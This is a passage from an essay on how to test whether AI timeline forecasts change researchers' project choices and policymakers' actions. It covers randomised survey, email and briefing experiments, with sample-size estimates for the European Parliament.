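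Even a forecaster's clear explanation for changing a forecast may not establish what caused the change. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 and said the main reason was an argument by Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic. But he added that the argument had probably convinced him because of recent events, such as slower gains from training larger models. Without the argument, he might have reached the same date a little later.

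These are also changes in belief, and a researcher who comes to expect powerful AI by 2032 may carry on with the same project. One who does change projects may be acting on a private estimate rather than a published forecast.

Citations are even weaker evidence. A thousand of them would show that many people had noticed a forecast, but not that anyone had done different research because of it. Researchers may cite a forecast to justify a project they had already chosen, and a grant applicant may cite one because the funder likes it. Critics also cite forecasts, as Marcus does when he calls *AI 2027* a work of fiction.

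Before a forecast comes out, it would help to ask researchers about their plans. Suppose a funder asked 200 applicants to rank three possible projects, randomly sent half of them a new timeline forecast, and let everyone revise their rankings a month later. New models released during that month would affect both groups, so a difference between the groups' revisions would show the forecast's influence. The funder would have to make clear that it had no preference, or applicants might choose whatever they thought would win the grant.

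### Experiments on policymakers

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen Brazilian mayors heard about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Hearing about the research made a mayor's municipality 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters, so the effect was on policy, not just on officials' beliefs.

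The letters were an unusually easy case, because they are cheap and a mayor can send them without a parliament's approval. The mayors also learned that a policy worked, whereas officials who read an AI timeline forecast learn only that something may happen and still have to decide what to do about it.

In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI policy organisation to email more than 7,000 US state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI and others gave expert information. Both kinds were about equally effective at getting legislators to engage, for example by opening links or signing up for an online event. The experiment shows that researchers can randomise messages about AI to a large number of politicians, but a legislator can open a link without changing a vote.

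Briefings could provide a better test. Ozcan's team has prepared five scenarios for European policymakers, ranging from slower progress to an explosion in AI's abilities, according to Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*. A team like this can't brief everyone at once, so it could draw lots to decide whom to brief first. Those still waiting would show what policymakers did without a briefing. Everyone would eventually be briefed, which might make officials more willing to take part.

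The team could also randomise which scenario each person heard about in most detail. If everyone received a briefing but half heard mainly about rapid progress, a difference between the groups would come from the forecast rather than from the briefing itself. Menon and Zhang's three dates served the same purpose. The team could measure outcomes using public records, such as the questions that members of parliament ask and the amendments they propose.

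The European Parliament has 720 members, about enough to detect a large effect. Suppose 30% of members would normally ask a question about advanced AI within a year, and a briefing raises this to 40%, an effect as large as the one on Brazilian mayors. Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives about 175 members per group for a 50% chance of detecting the difference, so two groups of 360 would give about an 80% chance. An effect of 3 percentage points would probably go undetected.

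Members who had a briefing might tell the others what they heard, which would make the estimated effect too small. Randomising by country would reduce the problem, but the European Union has only 27 member states. If 30% of governments would normally adopt some AI policy during the study, adoption rates in groups of 13 and 14 countries would have to differ by about 35 percentage points to be statistically significant.

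A law passed by the whole parliament is a single outcome, so choosing at random which members get early briefings can't alone show whether the briefings changed the law. Researchers could combine the experiment with process tracing. If members who received early briefings proposed more amendments on advanced AI than other members did, researchers could check the parliament's records to see which of those amendments made it into the final law.
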